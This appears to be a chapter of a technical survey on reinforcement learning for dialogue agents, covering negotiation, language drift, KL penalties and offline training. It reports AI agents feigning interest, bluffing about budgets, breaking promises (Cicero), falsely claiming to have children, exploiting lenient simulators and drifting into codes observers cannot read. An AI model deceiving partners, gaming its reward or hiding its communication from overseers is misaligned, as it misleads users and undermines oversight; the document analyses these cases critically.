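### Better deals, but fewer of them

Lewis and colleagues tested each agent against the likelihood model and against online workers, who believed they were negotiating with other people. The agent's score comes first in each pair.

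| Agent | Against the likelihood model | Against people | Deals reached with people (%) | Against people, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 5.4 / 5.5 | 4.7 / 5.8 | 76.5 | 6.2 / 7.6 |
| Reward training | 7.1 / 4.2 | 4.3 / 5.0 | 67.3 | 6.4 / 7.5 |
| Planning | 7.3 / 5.1 | 5.2 / 5.4 | 72.1 | 7.1 / 7.4 |
| Reward training and planning | 8.3 / 4.2 | 4.6 / 4.2 | 57.2 | 8.0 / 7.1 |

The agent with both remedies beat the likelihood agent by 8.3 points to 4.2. It also outscored people, by 4.6 to 4.2, but the likelihood agent had earned slightly more from them, 4.7. When it reached a deal with a person, it averaged 8.0 points, compared with the likelihood agent's 6.2. But it reached a deal only 57.2% of the time, which reduced its overall average to about 4.6 (8.0 × 0.572). Its human partners' scores fell much more, to an average of 4.2 points from the 5.8 that people averaged with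 the likelihood agent.

In negotiations with humans, agents trained by reinforcement learning outperformed likelihood agents on the deals they reached and on their margin over their partners. The paper's claim that they outperformed likelihood agents doesn't hold for the average score, which the training was meant to raise. Reward training alone lowered that score from 4.7 to 4.3, while planning alone raised it to 5.2, the best result in the study. The table gives no margins of error, so the gap between 4.6 and 4.7 means little. The 19-point fall in the share of negotiations that reached a deal is harder to attribute to chance.

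Lewis and colleagues found that these agents tended to reword the same demand turn after turn. The simulated partner usually gave in, but people often preferred to leave with nothing. The agents also annoyed people by opening a message with "Deal" and then making a different offer. In the human transcripts, messages that opened with "Deal" mostly came just before the end of the negotiation, so the model predicted that a partner who read "Deal" would stop bargaining.

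### A partner who gives in

*Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to the practice partner. About 80% of the human negotiations ended in a deal, so a model that imitates them agrees to almost anything. In one example, the simulated partner accepted two books that were worth nothing to it and let the trained agent have a hat worth 7 of its 10 points. An agent that practises against such a partner learns that it loses nothing by refusing to compromise.

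They tested this by changing the partner and keeping the reward, which was the agent's own points. The new agent practised against one that had already been through the standard training and so conceded little. If a negotiation reached 20 utterances, both sides got zero. About 100 people then negotiated with each agent. Negotiations ended without a deal 19.8% of the time with the standard agent and 9.7% of the time with the new one. People scored an average of 4.7 against the standard agent and 6.2 against the new one. The agents' own scores, 5.6 for the standard agent and 5.9 for the new one, didn't differ significantly.

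Practising against a more compliant partner had the opposite effect. Chawla and colleagues trained a selfish agent against a partner whose reward was its own points minus 0.75 times the gap between the two players' scores. The selfish agent then failed to reach a deal with people 24.4% of the time. Agents trained with the fairness reward failed only 5% to 6% of the time, whichever partner they practised with. So developers can change either the reward or the partner, but combining a selfish reward with a compliant partner works badly.

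Young and colleagues had warned in 2013 that a trained policy is extremely good at exploiting inconsistent behaviour in a user simulator, so it can score very well there and poorly with real callers. They suggested training on one simulator and testing on another. The same danger exists outside bargaining. A booking system trained on simulated travellers who accept any hotel will learn to offer the first one on the list.

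### Feigned interest

Lewis and colleagues also found that agents sometimes asked for items they didn't value, then gave those items up as a concession. In one negotiation over four books, two hats and a ball, only the hats had any value to the agent. It first offered the person the ball in return for everything else. When the person refused, the agent asked for just the hats. The person agreed, and the agent got all 10 points.

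Nobody had programmed this tactic. The researchers point out that a deceptive message should be improbable under the likelihood model, since the people in the data were generally honest, but can lead to a high score. Planning picks messages by expected score, and reward training makes high-scoring messages more common. Neither includes a penalty for misleading the partner.

The researchers conclude that their agents "learnt to deceive", which they say requires hypothesising about another agent's beliefs. The example doesn't establish that the agents did this, since a network could learn that large opening demands tend to precede good deals without representing what the partner believes. The person also ended up with 6 points, the same as if they had accepted an honest request for the hats. The researchers mention numerous cases but don't report how common they were. The paper does establish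 that optimising for points can produce misleading messages when honesty doesn't affect the score.

### The same approach with language models

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) returned to the game with GPT-3.5 in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*. In each of ten rounds, two copies of the model played 500 games, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the dialogues with above-average scores. This method resembles a crude policy gradient that gives those dialogues a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0.

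The model's average score against people rose from 0.8 to 4.9, and the share of games that ended in a deal rose from 13.3% to 76.5%. Almost all of the improvement came from reaching deals more often. Among the games against people that ended in a deal, scores did not correlate with the number of training rounds (a correlation of −0.04). The model learned to follow the rules and stop inventing items, but it did not learn to bargain better.

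Likelihood training achieved about the same result. GPT-3.5 scored 4.8 against people after fine-tuning on 300 of the human negotiations from 2017, and two rounds of self-play then raised its score to 5.7. The researchers had chosen only negotiations that ended with points, so the training text still depended partly on the outcome.

Liao and colleagues contrast their results with the deception reported in 2017. According to GPT-4's labels, the share of false or inconsistent messages fell from 27% to 6% during self-play. But the labels covered only false statements about an item's value, impossible proposals, and proposals that contradicted what the players had agreed. Asking for four worthless books fits none of these categories, so the drop doesn't show that the model stopped feigning interest.

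Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model to haggle over products listed on Amazon. The buyer has a secret budget B and the seller a secret cost C. If they agree on a price P, the buyer's reward is

R = (B − P) / |B − C|.

If the buyer's budget is $50 and the seller's cost is $30, buying at $35 earns the buyer a reward of 0.75. Ending without a deal earns 0, and offering more than the budget earns −1. The seller was another language model, and the software blocked any sale below its cost, so the buyer couldn't exploit a seller willing to sell at a loss.

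Early in training, the buyer learned to open with very low offers. Between the 12th and 20th iterations, its offers were so low that sellers kept walking away. It then learned to concede more, and later to open low again while still reaching a deal about 90% of the time. After training, its average reward was 0.77, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.4, and the two reached deals about equally often.

The buyer also learned to bluff. In one negotiation it had a budget of $56, opened at $10, and finally offered $30, saying "I can go no higher." This was false, though Liu and colleagues present it as persuasion. As in 2017, the reward did not depend on honesty.

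When GPT-5.4 played the seller, the trained buyer reached a deal only 75.0% of the time, compared with 91.4% for GPT-5.4 as the buyer. This time the trained buyer's better prices more than made up for the lost deals, and its average reward was 0.41, compared with 0.18 for GPT-5.4. However, Liu and colleagues tested the buyer only against other models, and people might refuse a deal because they dislike how the buyer behaves.

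## Keeping the language human while training for reward

A reward for the outcome of a conversation doesn't depend on whether the words are ordinary English. Suppose two agents earn a point whenever one of them picks the coloured block the other has in mind. If both swapped the meanings of "red" and "blue", they would earn just as many points but confuse any person who joined in. There are 24 ways to match four colour words to four colours, and all of them give the same reward if both agents use the same one, though only one is English.

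Training both agents together lets them shift from one code to another, because each only has to adapt to its partner. This is one source of language drift, in which a model's wording moves away from ordinary human language as it trains for reward.

### Guessing a picture

Das, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a game for two cooperating agents. The answerer sees a photograph. The questioner sees only a one-sentence caption, asks ten questions, and after each answer estimates the list of numbers that an image-recognition network would produce for the photograph. Both agents receive the same reward for each exchange:

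r = distance from the estimate to the true numbers before the exchange − distance after it.

They first tried reward training from scratch in an artificial world of 64 objects, combining four shapes, four colours and four styles. The agents could communicate only in symbols with no assigned meaning. The questioner learned to use X to ask about colour, Y about shape and Z about style, and the answerer replied with a number for each value. This code appeared only because the vocabulary was tiny. With 64 or more symbols, the answerer ignored the question and sent one symbol that identified the whole object.

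The researchers saw no point in having the agents reinvent English to discuss real photographs, so they began with likelihood training on human conversations about 68,000 photographs. They then introduced the reward gradually, at first only for the last of the ten rounds, and the agents kept using English. When people read the conversations and tried to pick out the photograph from 16, they ranked the correct one 2.73 on average, compared with 3.70 when the agents had only likelihood training. The reward also reduced generic replies. The answerer trained only on likelihood often said "I can't see", which doesn't help a questioner find the picture, while the reward-trained one gave more detail.

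Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games*, then had people take the questioner's place. People needed 6.86 guesses on average with the likelihood-trained answerer and 7.19 with the reward-trained one, a difference well within the margin of error. The paper concludes that improvements measured when machines talk to each other don't seem to predict improvements when they talk to people.

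The paper's figures suggest a narrower conclusion. Changing the answerer made little difference to machine questioners either. The likelihood-trained questioner went from 5.6 guesses to 5.3, and the reward-trained questioner needed 4.7 with both answerers. Most of the improvement in machine-only pairs came from the reward-trained questioner, which the study never paired with people.

### Perfect scores in an unreadable code

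In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) returned to the artificial world to find out when agents invent a code that people can follow. The questioner must report two attributes of a hidden object, such as its colour and shape. Only the answerer sees the object, and only the questioner knows which attributes to report. Each agent sends one symbol in each of two rounds. Both then receive a reward of 1 for a correct report and −10 for a wrong one. The researchers trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest.

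| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer has memory | Correct on training objects (%) | Correct on new objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100 | 25.6 |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100 | 38.5 |
| 3 | 4 | No | 100 | 74.4 |

All three pairs earned a perfect reward in training, so the reward did not show how different their codes were. With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own names, so objects that had never come up in training had no name. For example, both "14, 31" and "40, 1" meant a filled red triangle.

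The agents didn't use one symbol for each colour, shape and style, though twelve symbols would have been just enough for that. The questioner used its first symbol to tell the answerer which two attributes it needed. The answerer then used its two replies together to identify one of the 16 possible combinations. Twelve symbols over two rounds allow 144 pairs of replies, which left ample room for arbitrary assignments, and a symbol had no fixed meaning on its own.

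Removing the answerer's memory made this impossible. The answerer could no longer tell the first round from the second, so each reply had to answer the current question. Y came to mean "shape", and 2 in reply to Y meant "square". A person could learn this code from a small table, and it also worked best on new objects. The comparison is rough because about 13 held-out objects with six tasks each make only about 78 test cases.

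An assistant that discusses printers and flights needs more than four symbols. Developers therefore start with a model that already writes English and try to prevent training for reward from degrading its English.

### How much English is lost

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured drift with a translation game. One agent translates a French sentence into English, and a second translates that English into German. The first agent's reward is the log-probability the second assigns to the correct German sentence. The researchers also had correct English translations but used them only to measure drift. The table gives BLEU scores, where higher means closer to a human translation.

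| Training during the game | English message | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| German translator only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both agents, reward alone | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, plus a reward for fluent English | 23.60 | 27.67 |
| Both, plus rewards for fluency and for matching a picture | 24.75 | 28.08 |

When the agents were trained on the reward alone, the English score fell by more than half, while the German score ended only about two points higher than when only the German translator adapted. One English message about an old man in a black jacket ended with the word "table" six times and never mentioned a man, but its German translation did. In another run, the agents used "punk" for "child" in 15 of 35 cases. Nothing in the training data linked the two words, so the agents had invented the new meaning themselves.

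The fluency reward came from a separate language model that was given only the English. That model can't detect when a fluent sentence has the wrong meaning, so Lee and colleagues added a reward for matching a photograph of the scene. Keeping to English didn't lower the final score in this game, since both rewards also improved the German. The researchers suggest that the photographs helped by limiting the codes the agents could drift into.

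### Freezing the partner and going back to human text

In the negotiation game, Lewis and colleagues kept the practice partner fixed because training both agents led them away from human language. With a fixed partner, the pair can't drift to a new meaning for "hat", but the two agents also can't adapt to each other. In the photograph game, training only one agent for reward gave worse guesses than training both.

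The trained agent can also exploit a fixed partner, as in the earlier negotiation experiments. In *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019) repeated the negotiation experiment with a fixed partner. Their agent used only five different messages across all its test negotiations, down from 109, and kept insisting on the hat and ball until the simulated partner gave in.

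That agent was also trained regularly on human text, through the same mix of reward and likelihood updates that Lewis and colleagues used. In the 2017 experiment, the mix kept perplexity on human messages nearly level, at 5.47 before reward training and 5.86 after. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a value of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. A rise doesn't always mean worse English, because an agent that bargains harder than people do will also predict their messages less accurately.

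Mixing likelihood updates into reward training pulls the model back towards everything in the corpus, including the habits that reward training was meant to change. On MultiWOZ, a set of booking conversations, Zhao and colleagues found that even one likelihood update per 100 reward updates limited the reward, though it made the replies more readable.

In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) replaced the human text with text from a copy of the agent. They trained the copy for reward, had the original agent imitate its messages, then repeated the cycle with a new copy. This reduced drift and improved task scores compared with their baselines in a toy game and a translation game, but each cycle requires two rounds of training.

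### A penalty for leaving the original model

Developers of large language models more often subtract a penalty from the reward, as they do in preference tuning. The quantity to raise becomes

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed copy from before reward training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

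KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)].

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers usually estimate the KL divergence between the new model and the original token by token, as the difference between the log-probabilities the two models give each token the new model wrote.

In an invented example, a dialogue system can send one of two messages. A plain English sentence earns a reward of 0.8 and has a probability of 0.99 under the original model. A garbled string earns 1.0, because the partner has learned to decode it, but has a probability of 0.01. Always sending the string gives a divergence from the original model of log(1/0.01) = 4.61, while always sending the sentence gives 0.01.

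| β | Always the sentence | Always the string |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

The string scores higher until β reaches about 0.044. The best policy mixes the two, using the string more than 99% of the time at β = 0.02 and 7% of the time at β = 0.1.

This penalty can catch some drift that a fluency reward misses. The original translator would rarely have written "punk" for the French word for child, so the penalty applies even when the sentence is fluent. But it also applies to anything else the original model seldom wrote, however useful. If that model asked a clarifying question only 2% of the time in some situation, always asking would have a divergence of 3.91. At β = 0.1, it would have to raise the reward by about 0.39 to offset the penalty.

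Setting β too low can quickly ruin the language. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that had to discuss which player was a murderer. With a weak penalty, every model switched from natural language to random tokens after a few iterations and stopped improving. Some models also stopped speaking in discussions, which is hard to prevent with only a penalty on strange wording.

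The penalty is still common but no longer universal. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) describes it as typical of current methods and warns that removing it often leads to incoherent output. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a model for materials science, includes it partly to keep the model's language from degrading. But *Scaling Up RL* (2025) notes that several recent projects on reasoning models argued for dropping it, because a model learning to reason at length has to move away from its starting point anyway.

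*Scaling Up RL* kept the penalty when training a model that had already been fine-tuned. As training went on, the penalty began to outweigh the reward, so the developers periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training. Each replacement resets the measured divergence to zero, so the penalty limits how far the model moves between replacements but not how far it ends up from the original.

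### Rewarding the choice of what to say

Zhao and colleagues took a different approach, which was to keep the reward away from the words. They split the model in two. One part reads the conversation c and chooses a latent action z, an internal code for what to say. The other part turns z into a sentence:

p(reply | c) = Σ_z p(z | c) · p(reply | z).

In the main version, z consists of ten variables with 20 possible values each, which allows about 10 trillion combinations. Nobody defines what the values mean. Both parts first learn from human conversations by likelihood training. Reward training then applies the policy gradient only to p(z | c) and leaves the wording part unchanged. Credit is also easier to assign because the model makes one choice per turn instead of one per word.

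The table shows results on MultiWOZ, where a conversation counts as a success if the system supplies everything the user asked for.

| System | Success (%) | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, likelihood only | 61.0 | 3.98 | 18.9 |
| Ordinary model, reward on every word | 79.1 | 17.11 | 1.4 |
| Latent actions, likelihood only | 57.4 | 4.05 | 19.1 |
| Latent actions, reward on the choice of action | 79.2 | 5.22 | 12.8 |

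The paper reports an improvement of 18.2 percentage points over the previous best system, the ordinary likelihood model in the first row. Rewarding every word raised success by almost as much, but latent actions kept the replies readable. The word-level model had learned to string together train numbers, places and days, which met the scoring program's criteria. The researchers inserted each reply into a recorded conversation that continued as before, so no user had to understand it.

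To compare systems on both counts, Zhao and colleagues introduced a curve of the best reward within a perplexity limit. They save the model repeatedly during training and record the reward Rᵢ and perplexity pᵢ of each version. The height of the curve at a limit x is

y(x) = the largest Rᵢ among versions with pᵢ < x.

In the negotiation game, the final word-level agent earned a reward of 7.61 at a perplexity of 8.23, and the latent-action agent earned 7.27 at 6.14. The word-level agent did better on reward alone, but a perplexity limit of 7 would exclude it. The latent-action agent also used a wider range of messages after training, 202 instead of 58.

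The wording part still limits what the agent can learn, because it can only express what it picked up from human conversations and may produce poor sentences from unfamiliar codes. BLEU fell from 19.1 to 12.8, which shows that replies can change a lot even when the wording part doesn't.

### Planning a move and then talking about it

Cicero, which Meta presented in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), also separated the decision from the wording, but its plans were moves that a person could read. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private, with no binding promises, and then move their armies at the same time.

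Cicero's planner predicts what each player will do from the board and the conversations. It then looks for a move that does well against those predictions, with a penalty for straying too far from how people play. A language model receives the planned move and a desired move for the other player, and writes a message to fit them. Meta's researchers trained this model on human games, after labelling messages with the moves they seemed to refer to. Because they used likelihood training, no reward acted on the model's wording. Filters then remove messages that are nonsensical or strategically harmful.

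In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game. This is much stronger evidence of success with people than the small negotiation studies provide, but it doesn't show how much the conversation contributed. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran about two dozen further games for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* and concluded that Cicero won mainly through strategy and was worse than people at persuasion.

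*AI deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) disputes Meta's description of Cicero as largely honest. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea and then promised to protect England there. Basing messages on a plan doesn't prevent this, because the plan can change after a promise and Cicero can tell different players different parts of it. It also doesn't keep Cicero truthful about things unrelated to the moves. After a technical failure, for example, Cicero explained its absence by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

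### Drift in current language models

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before answering, but their training usually rewards only the answer. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) collects signs that the language of this reasoning drifts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, mixed English and Chinese. A penalty for mixing languages made its reasoning easier to read but lowered its performance.

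Users also complain about messages meant for them. Sullivan and Koller cite "Claudish", a nickname for the clipped style of Anthropic's Claude models, and give the example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. Examples like this don't show that reward training caused the style.

To test the cause, Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on school arithmetic, either by reward or by likelihood on written solutions, with five runs of each. Other models then read part of a solution without the question and guessed which answer it would reach. For Llama and Gemma, solutions from the reward-trained versions were harder to follow than those from the likelihood-trained versions, even when accuracy was similar. For both, models from different reward-trained runs also had more trouble following one another than models from different likelihood-trained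 runs did.

Reward training barely changed how well other models could follow Qwen's solutions. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift comes from learning something new. This is plausible, but Qwen is the only one of the three models that provides a contrast.

They also prove that reward training on answers permits unlimited drift, while likelihood training doesn't, and that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. The second result doesn't show that good reasoning has to become unreadable, because their measure of drift grows without limit as a model stops producing anything people sometimes write, including wrong answers. A model that reasoned in perfect English and never made a mistake would therefore count as having drifted infinitely far.

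When models talk to each other, the risk resembles the one in the 2017 games. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes testing agents on shared events and restricting them to terms that the tests show they use in the same way. This cut disagreements between fine-tuned language models by 51%. But some unreadable exchanges are deliberate. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers asked models to invent efficient codes, which the models often understood better than people did. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes systems that pass internal states to each other instead of text, which is faster but leaves nothing for an observer to read.

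## Learning goals from recorded and imagined conversations

Training a dialogue policy with rewards normally requires a constant supply of new conversations. An untrained policy wastes real users' time with wrong bookings and repeated questions, and it can learn to exploit simulated users. Offline reinforcement learning instead trains on a fixed set of conversations, each scored for its outcome.

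The simplest way to use the scores is to discard the failed conversations and apply likelihood training to the rest. This wastes information, since failed conversations can contain good questions, and it also trains the model on any mistakes in the successful ones.

### Changing the task to fit the conversation

Snell, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Context-Aware Language Modeling for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, also used the failures. They worked with AirDialogue, a collection of about 402,000 conversations between customers and flight agents. In its booking task, the customer has 12 requirements, and the agent has a table of 30 flights that the customer can't see. The agent must book a flight that meets every requirement or correctly say that there isn't one.

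Suppose a customer wants a direct flight from Austin to Boston for under $300. The agent says that there are none, but the flight table lists one for $250. A model that imitates this conversation learns to overlook flights. Snell and colleagues keep the conversation and replace the table, drawing new ones at random until the agent's final action is correct. If the new table has no direct flight under $300, the agent's reply is correct. They can also pair a successful booking with many tables, so that the model practises finding the right flight among different alternatives. They call this task relabelling and the whole method CALM.

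Relabelling works only if the change wouldn't have affected what the customer said. Customers can't see the table, so replacing it is mostly safe, but replacing the destination they asked for would make the conversation incoherent. Snell and colleagues also warn against relabelling negotiations. If an agent wanted the hats and got only the ball, raising the ball's value would make a bad outcome count as a good one. But the agent got the ball because its partner kept the hats, so the model would learn to rely on its partner happening to leave it the items it values.

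CALM completed 88% of tasks, 7 percentage points more than the previous best system. This equals the published figure for human agents, but the two results are only roughly comparable because CALM was talking to a bot that played the customer. Earlier systems also did better with this bot than in their own published tests, sometimes by more than 8 points.

A model trained with ordinary likelihood on only successful conversations completed 38% of tasks, yet its responses were slightly closer to the human agents' than CALM's were, with a BLEU score of 35.8 against 32.9. The last few messages are much more useful than a table of flights for predicting an agent's next words, so a model can achieve a low loss while mostly ignoring the table.

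CALM therefore also trains the model to predict which flight the agent chose. Before it sees any dialogue, the model trains on 4 million examples that contain only a table, a customer's requirements and the correct action. Success fell to 66% without relabelling, to 39% without these examples, and to 42% without either, so relabelling helped only when the model had already learned to search a table.

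### Estimating what a reply is worth

CALM still imitates whole conversations, and Snell and colleagues acknowledge that other methods can combine the good parts of several. These methods estimate Q(s, a), the expected final score if the agent makes choice a after conversation s, and V(s), the value of the best available choice. Training fits the estimates to

Q(s, a) ≈ r + γV(s′), where V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a).

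Here s′ is the conversation when the agent next has to choose, and the reward r is zero until the end.

Suppose one recorded travel agent asks about the customer's budget, learns that it is small and recommends a luxury resort anyway. The customer leaves. In another conversation, the customer volunteers that money is tight, and the agent sells them a cheap food tour. Neither agent asked about the budget and then used the answer. But the sale in the second conversation leads to a high value for knowing that the budget is small, and the equation carries this value back to the question in the first. This works only if the network treats the two situations as alike, even if the transcripts share few words.

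The values then adjust the probabilities of an ordinary language model:

π(a | s) ∝ π_LM(a | s) · exp(α(Q(s, a) − V(s))).

If the language model asks about the budget 2% of the time and otherwise recommends something immediately, and asking has a value of 0.8 and recommending has a value of 0.3, then at α = 10 the new policy asks about 75% of the time. Real systems usually make this adjustment one token at a time.

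The value estimates are least reliable for replies that don't appear in the data. Some will be too high by chance, and taking the maximum favours those. An offline system can't correct these errors by trying the replies, as a live system would, so they spread to the estimates for earlier turns. Offline methods therefore keep their estimates deliberately pessimistic, which also makes them less likely to discover a good reply that nobody in the data tried.

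### Imagined conversations

Few developers have thousands of scored conversations for a new task. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations*, had GPT-3.5 write them. They reasoned that a language model can imitate what people might say even if it is poor at choosing what an agent should say. The process had three steps:

1. GPT-3.5 listed types of user, such as an indecisive traveller or one on a small budget.
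2. It wrote conversations with these users, following an instruction about whether the agent should succeed or fail.
3. It revised the conversations, mainly so that users didn't reveal everything about themselves at the start.

The researchers then trained GPT-2, a much smaller model, on the results using offline reinforcement learning. One task was to explain a technical concept to someone whose background the agent had to discover. The other was to recommend one of 18 holiday activities. Twelve people talked to both the trained GPT-2 and GPT-3.5 and rated each on a five-point scale. GPT-3.5 had been instructed to gather information about the user.

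| Rating | Teaching (GPT-3.5 / trained GPT-2) | Travel (GPT-3.5 / trained GPT-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Accomplished the task | 3.4 / 4.3 | 3.8 / 4.1 |
| Natural conversation | 2.3 / 3.8 | 2.9 / 3.7 |
| Useful questions | 3.3 / 4.0 | 2.9 / 4.0 |
| Overall satisfaction | 2.4 / 4.2 | 3.5 / 4.1 |

A small model trained on GPT-3.5's conversations did better than GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 tended to send a questionnaire, while the trained model asked one question at a time. With 50 simulated travellers, the trained model's first recommendation was right 44% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. Their final success rates were much closer, at 86% and 82%, because GPT-3.5 often kept listing activities until one was right.

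It is less clear how much reinforcement learning contributed, because imitating the written conversations might also have produced short, natural messages. Hong and colleagues compared the two methods only on difficult cases they had picked themselves, such as a student who overestimates their knowledge, and they expected little difference with typical users. People who read the resulting conversations rated the reinforcement learning agent 3.9 for accomplishing the teaching task and the imitating agent 2.4. For travel, the ratings were 3.8 and 1.4.

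A more basic weakness of the scores in the training data is that the outcome was set before GPT-3.5 wrote the conversation. If GPT-3.5 wrongly portrays travellers as enjoying questions about their childhood holidays, those questions will appear in successful conversations and earn a high value. Offline training can find the best strategy for these imagined users, but it can't correct GPT-3.5's errors about real ones.

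### Rewriting weak turns in hindsight

A follow-up, *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024), started instead from real conversations, 1,053 offering emotional support and 1,017 in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to Save the Children. GPT-3.5 read each finished conversation and suggested better versions of three messages. Improving a message afterwards is easier than choosing well at the time, because the other person's reaction shows what went wrong. The researchers put one of the new messages into the conversation, had a second model continue from there, and had a language model score the result. They then used offline reinforcement learning on the old and new conversations together.

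The second model simulates how the user would have reacted to the better message. Standard language models simulated users who were too agreeable, so the researchers fine-tuned one on the real conversations. They trained another on the lowest-scoring quarter of those conversations to simulate more difficult users.

Fifteen people tried the support agents and rated their negative emotions before and after. The ratings fell by an average of 1.7 points with the new agent, 1.4 with one that imitated the best conversations, and 1.1 with one trained on purely imagined conversations.

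The persuasion results are weaker. With simulated donors, the new agent's average reward, based on the amount pledged, was 0.85, compared with 0.64 for the agent trained on imagined conversations. With 15 real people, the averages were 0.57 and 0.52, a negligible difference given how much donations varied. Hong and colleagues point out that half of the simulated donors were unfriendly or sceptical. GPT-3.5 also played the simulated donors, so the agent may have learned arguments that work on GPT-3.5.

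When one person said they had their own children to worry about, the new agent replied, "I have children of my own". The claim was false, but the paper presents the conversation as an example of adapting to the user.

### Offline training against live practice

Offline training also leaves a system unprepared for the effects of its own messages. If it asks an odd question, the user may give an odd answer, and the system must then continue a conversation unlike any in its training data. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) describes the same problem in training on conversation histories written by an earlier model, and proposes generating new conversations with the current model instead.

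Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, derive a limit on how far the problem can grow. Let εᵢ measure how much a new policy differs from the recorded one at turn i, counting from 0. Over H turns, their total rewards can differ by at most

R_max · Σᵢ (H − i) εᵢ,

where R_max is the largest possible reward for one turn. A change at one turn can affect every later turn, so early changes count most. If ε is the same throughout, the sum is 55ε for 10 turns and 210ε for 20. This is a worst case, and it also limits how much better the new policy can be. The same formula applies to differences between simulated and real users, so live practice with a poor simulator can go wrong in the same way.

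Wang and colleagues tested this with a small open model, Gemma 3 4B.

| Training | Maths accuracy (%) | Document editing (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Fixed conversation histories | 85.0 | 33.8 |
| Live practice, prompted simulator | 89.3 | 26.1 |
| Live practice, fine-tuned simulator | 91.5 | 34.6 |

Live practice helped with maths, but practice with a prompted simulator made document editing worse than no training. Such simulators often accepted wrong answers or gave away the right ones. Fine-tuning the simulator fixed the damage, but in editing, practice with the fine-tuned simulator beat training on fixed histories by less than the variation between runs. The paper says that fine-tuning aligned the simulator with human behaviour, yet the fine-tuning examples came from a larger language model. *MIMESIS* (2026) also uses live practice. It trains a simulated user first,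 then keeps it fixed while the agent practises.

Combining the two approaches can work better than either alone. *IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to ask nine questions before a research assistant writes a long report. The agent learned first from prepared conversations and then also from conversations with a simulated user, where it lost reward for repetitive or irrelevant questions.

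| Training | Score on prepared conversations | Questions that matched a user's hidden preferences (%) | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 2.43 | 36.4 | 43.7 |
| Offline stage only | 2.43 | 22.9 | 42.9 |
| No offline stage | 1.65 | 16.2 | 39.8 |
| Both stages, no penalties | 2.43 | 12.7 | 42.0 |

Agents with and without simulated practice had the same offline score, even though they differed greatly in how well they handled a conversation. But simulated practice without penalties was worse than no simulated practice. The effect on the finished reports was small, and a report written without any questions scored 39.4.

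Learning from real conversations between experts and clients can avoid the need for both simulators and value estimates. *Grounded in Reality* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 1,600 conversations between pharmacists and patients. At each turn, a language model read the rest of the conversation and listed what the pharmacist went on to find out. The system then earned a reward for asking about something on that list, or for stopping when nothing was left. The share of precisely targeted questions rose from 13% to 41% for a 7-billion-parameter model, while imitating the pharmacists word for word reduced it to 8%. But the method assumes that the pharmacist asked about the right things, so a system can't learn to ask about an allergy that the pharmacist forgot to ask about.

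Alibaba, the company behind the study, put a larger version into a live service that recommends over-the-counter medicines. In a four-week test, the system collected complete information in 93% of cases. Its conversations led to a purchase 1.87 times as often as those in past data from a service staffed by people. The paper describes the system as outperforming human experts, but a purchase doesn't show that the patient got the right medicine.

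## Rewarding a reply for what it leads to

Preference tuning usually scores each reply by itself, so a question gets no credit for the better answer it makes possible. The alternative is to score the conversation each reply leads to.

### An example with two turns

Suppose a customer asks a help desk for a printer driver without naming the printer. Of the customers who do this, 60% own model A and the rest own model B. The assistant can send the driver for model A or ask which printer the customer has. The conversation ends after two replies from the assistant. The reward is 1 if the customer gets the right driver, minus 0.1 if the customer had to write a second message.

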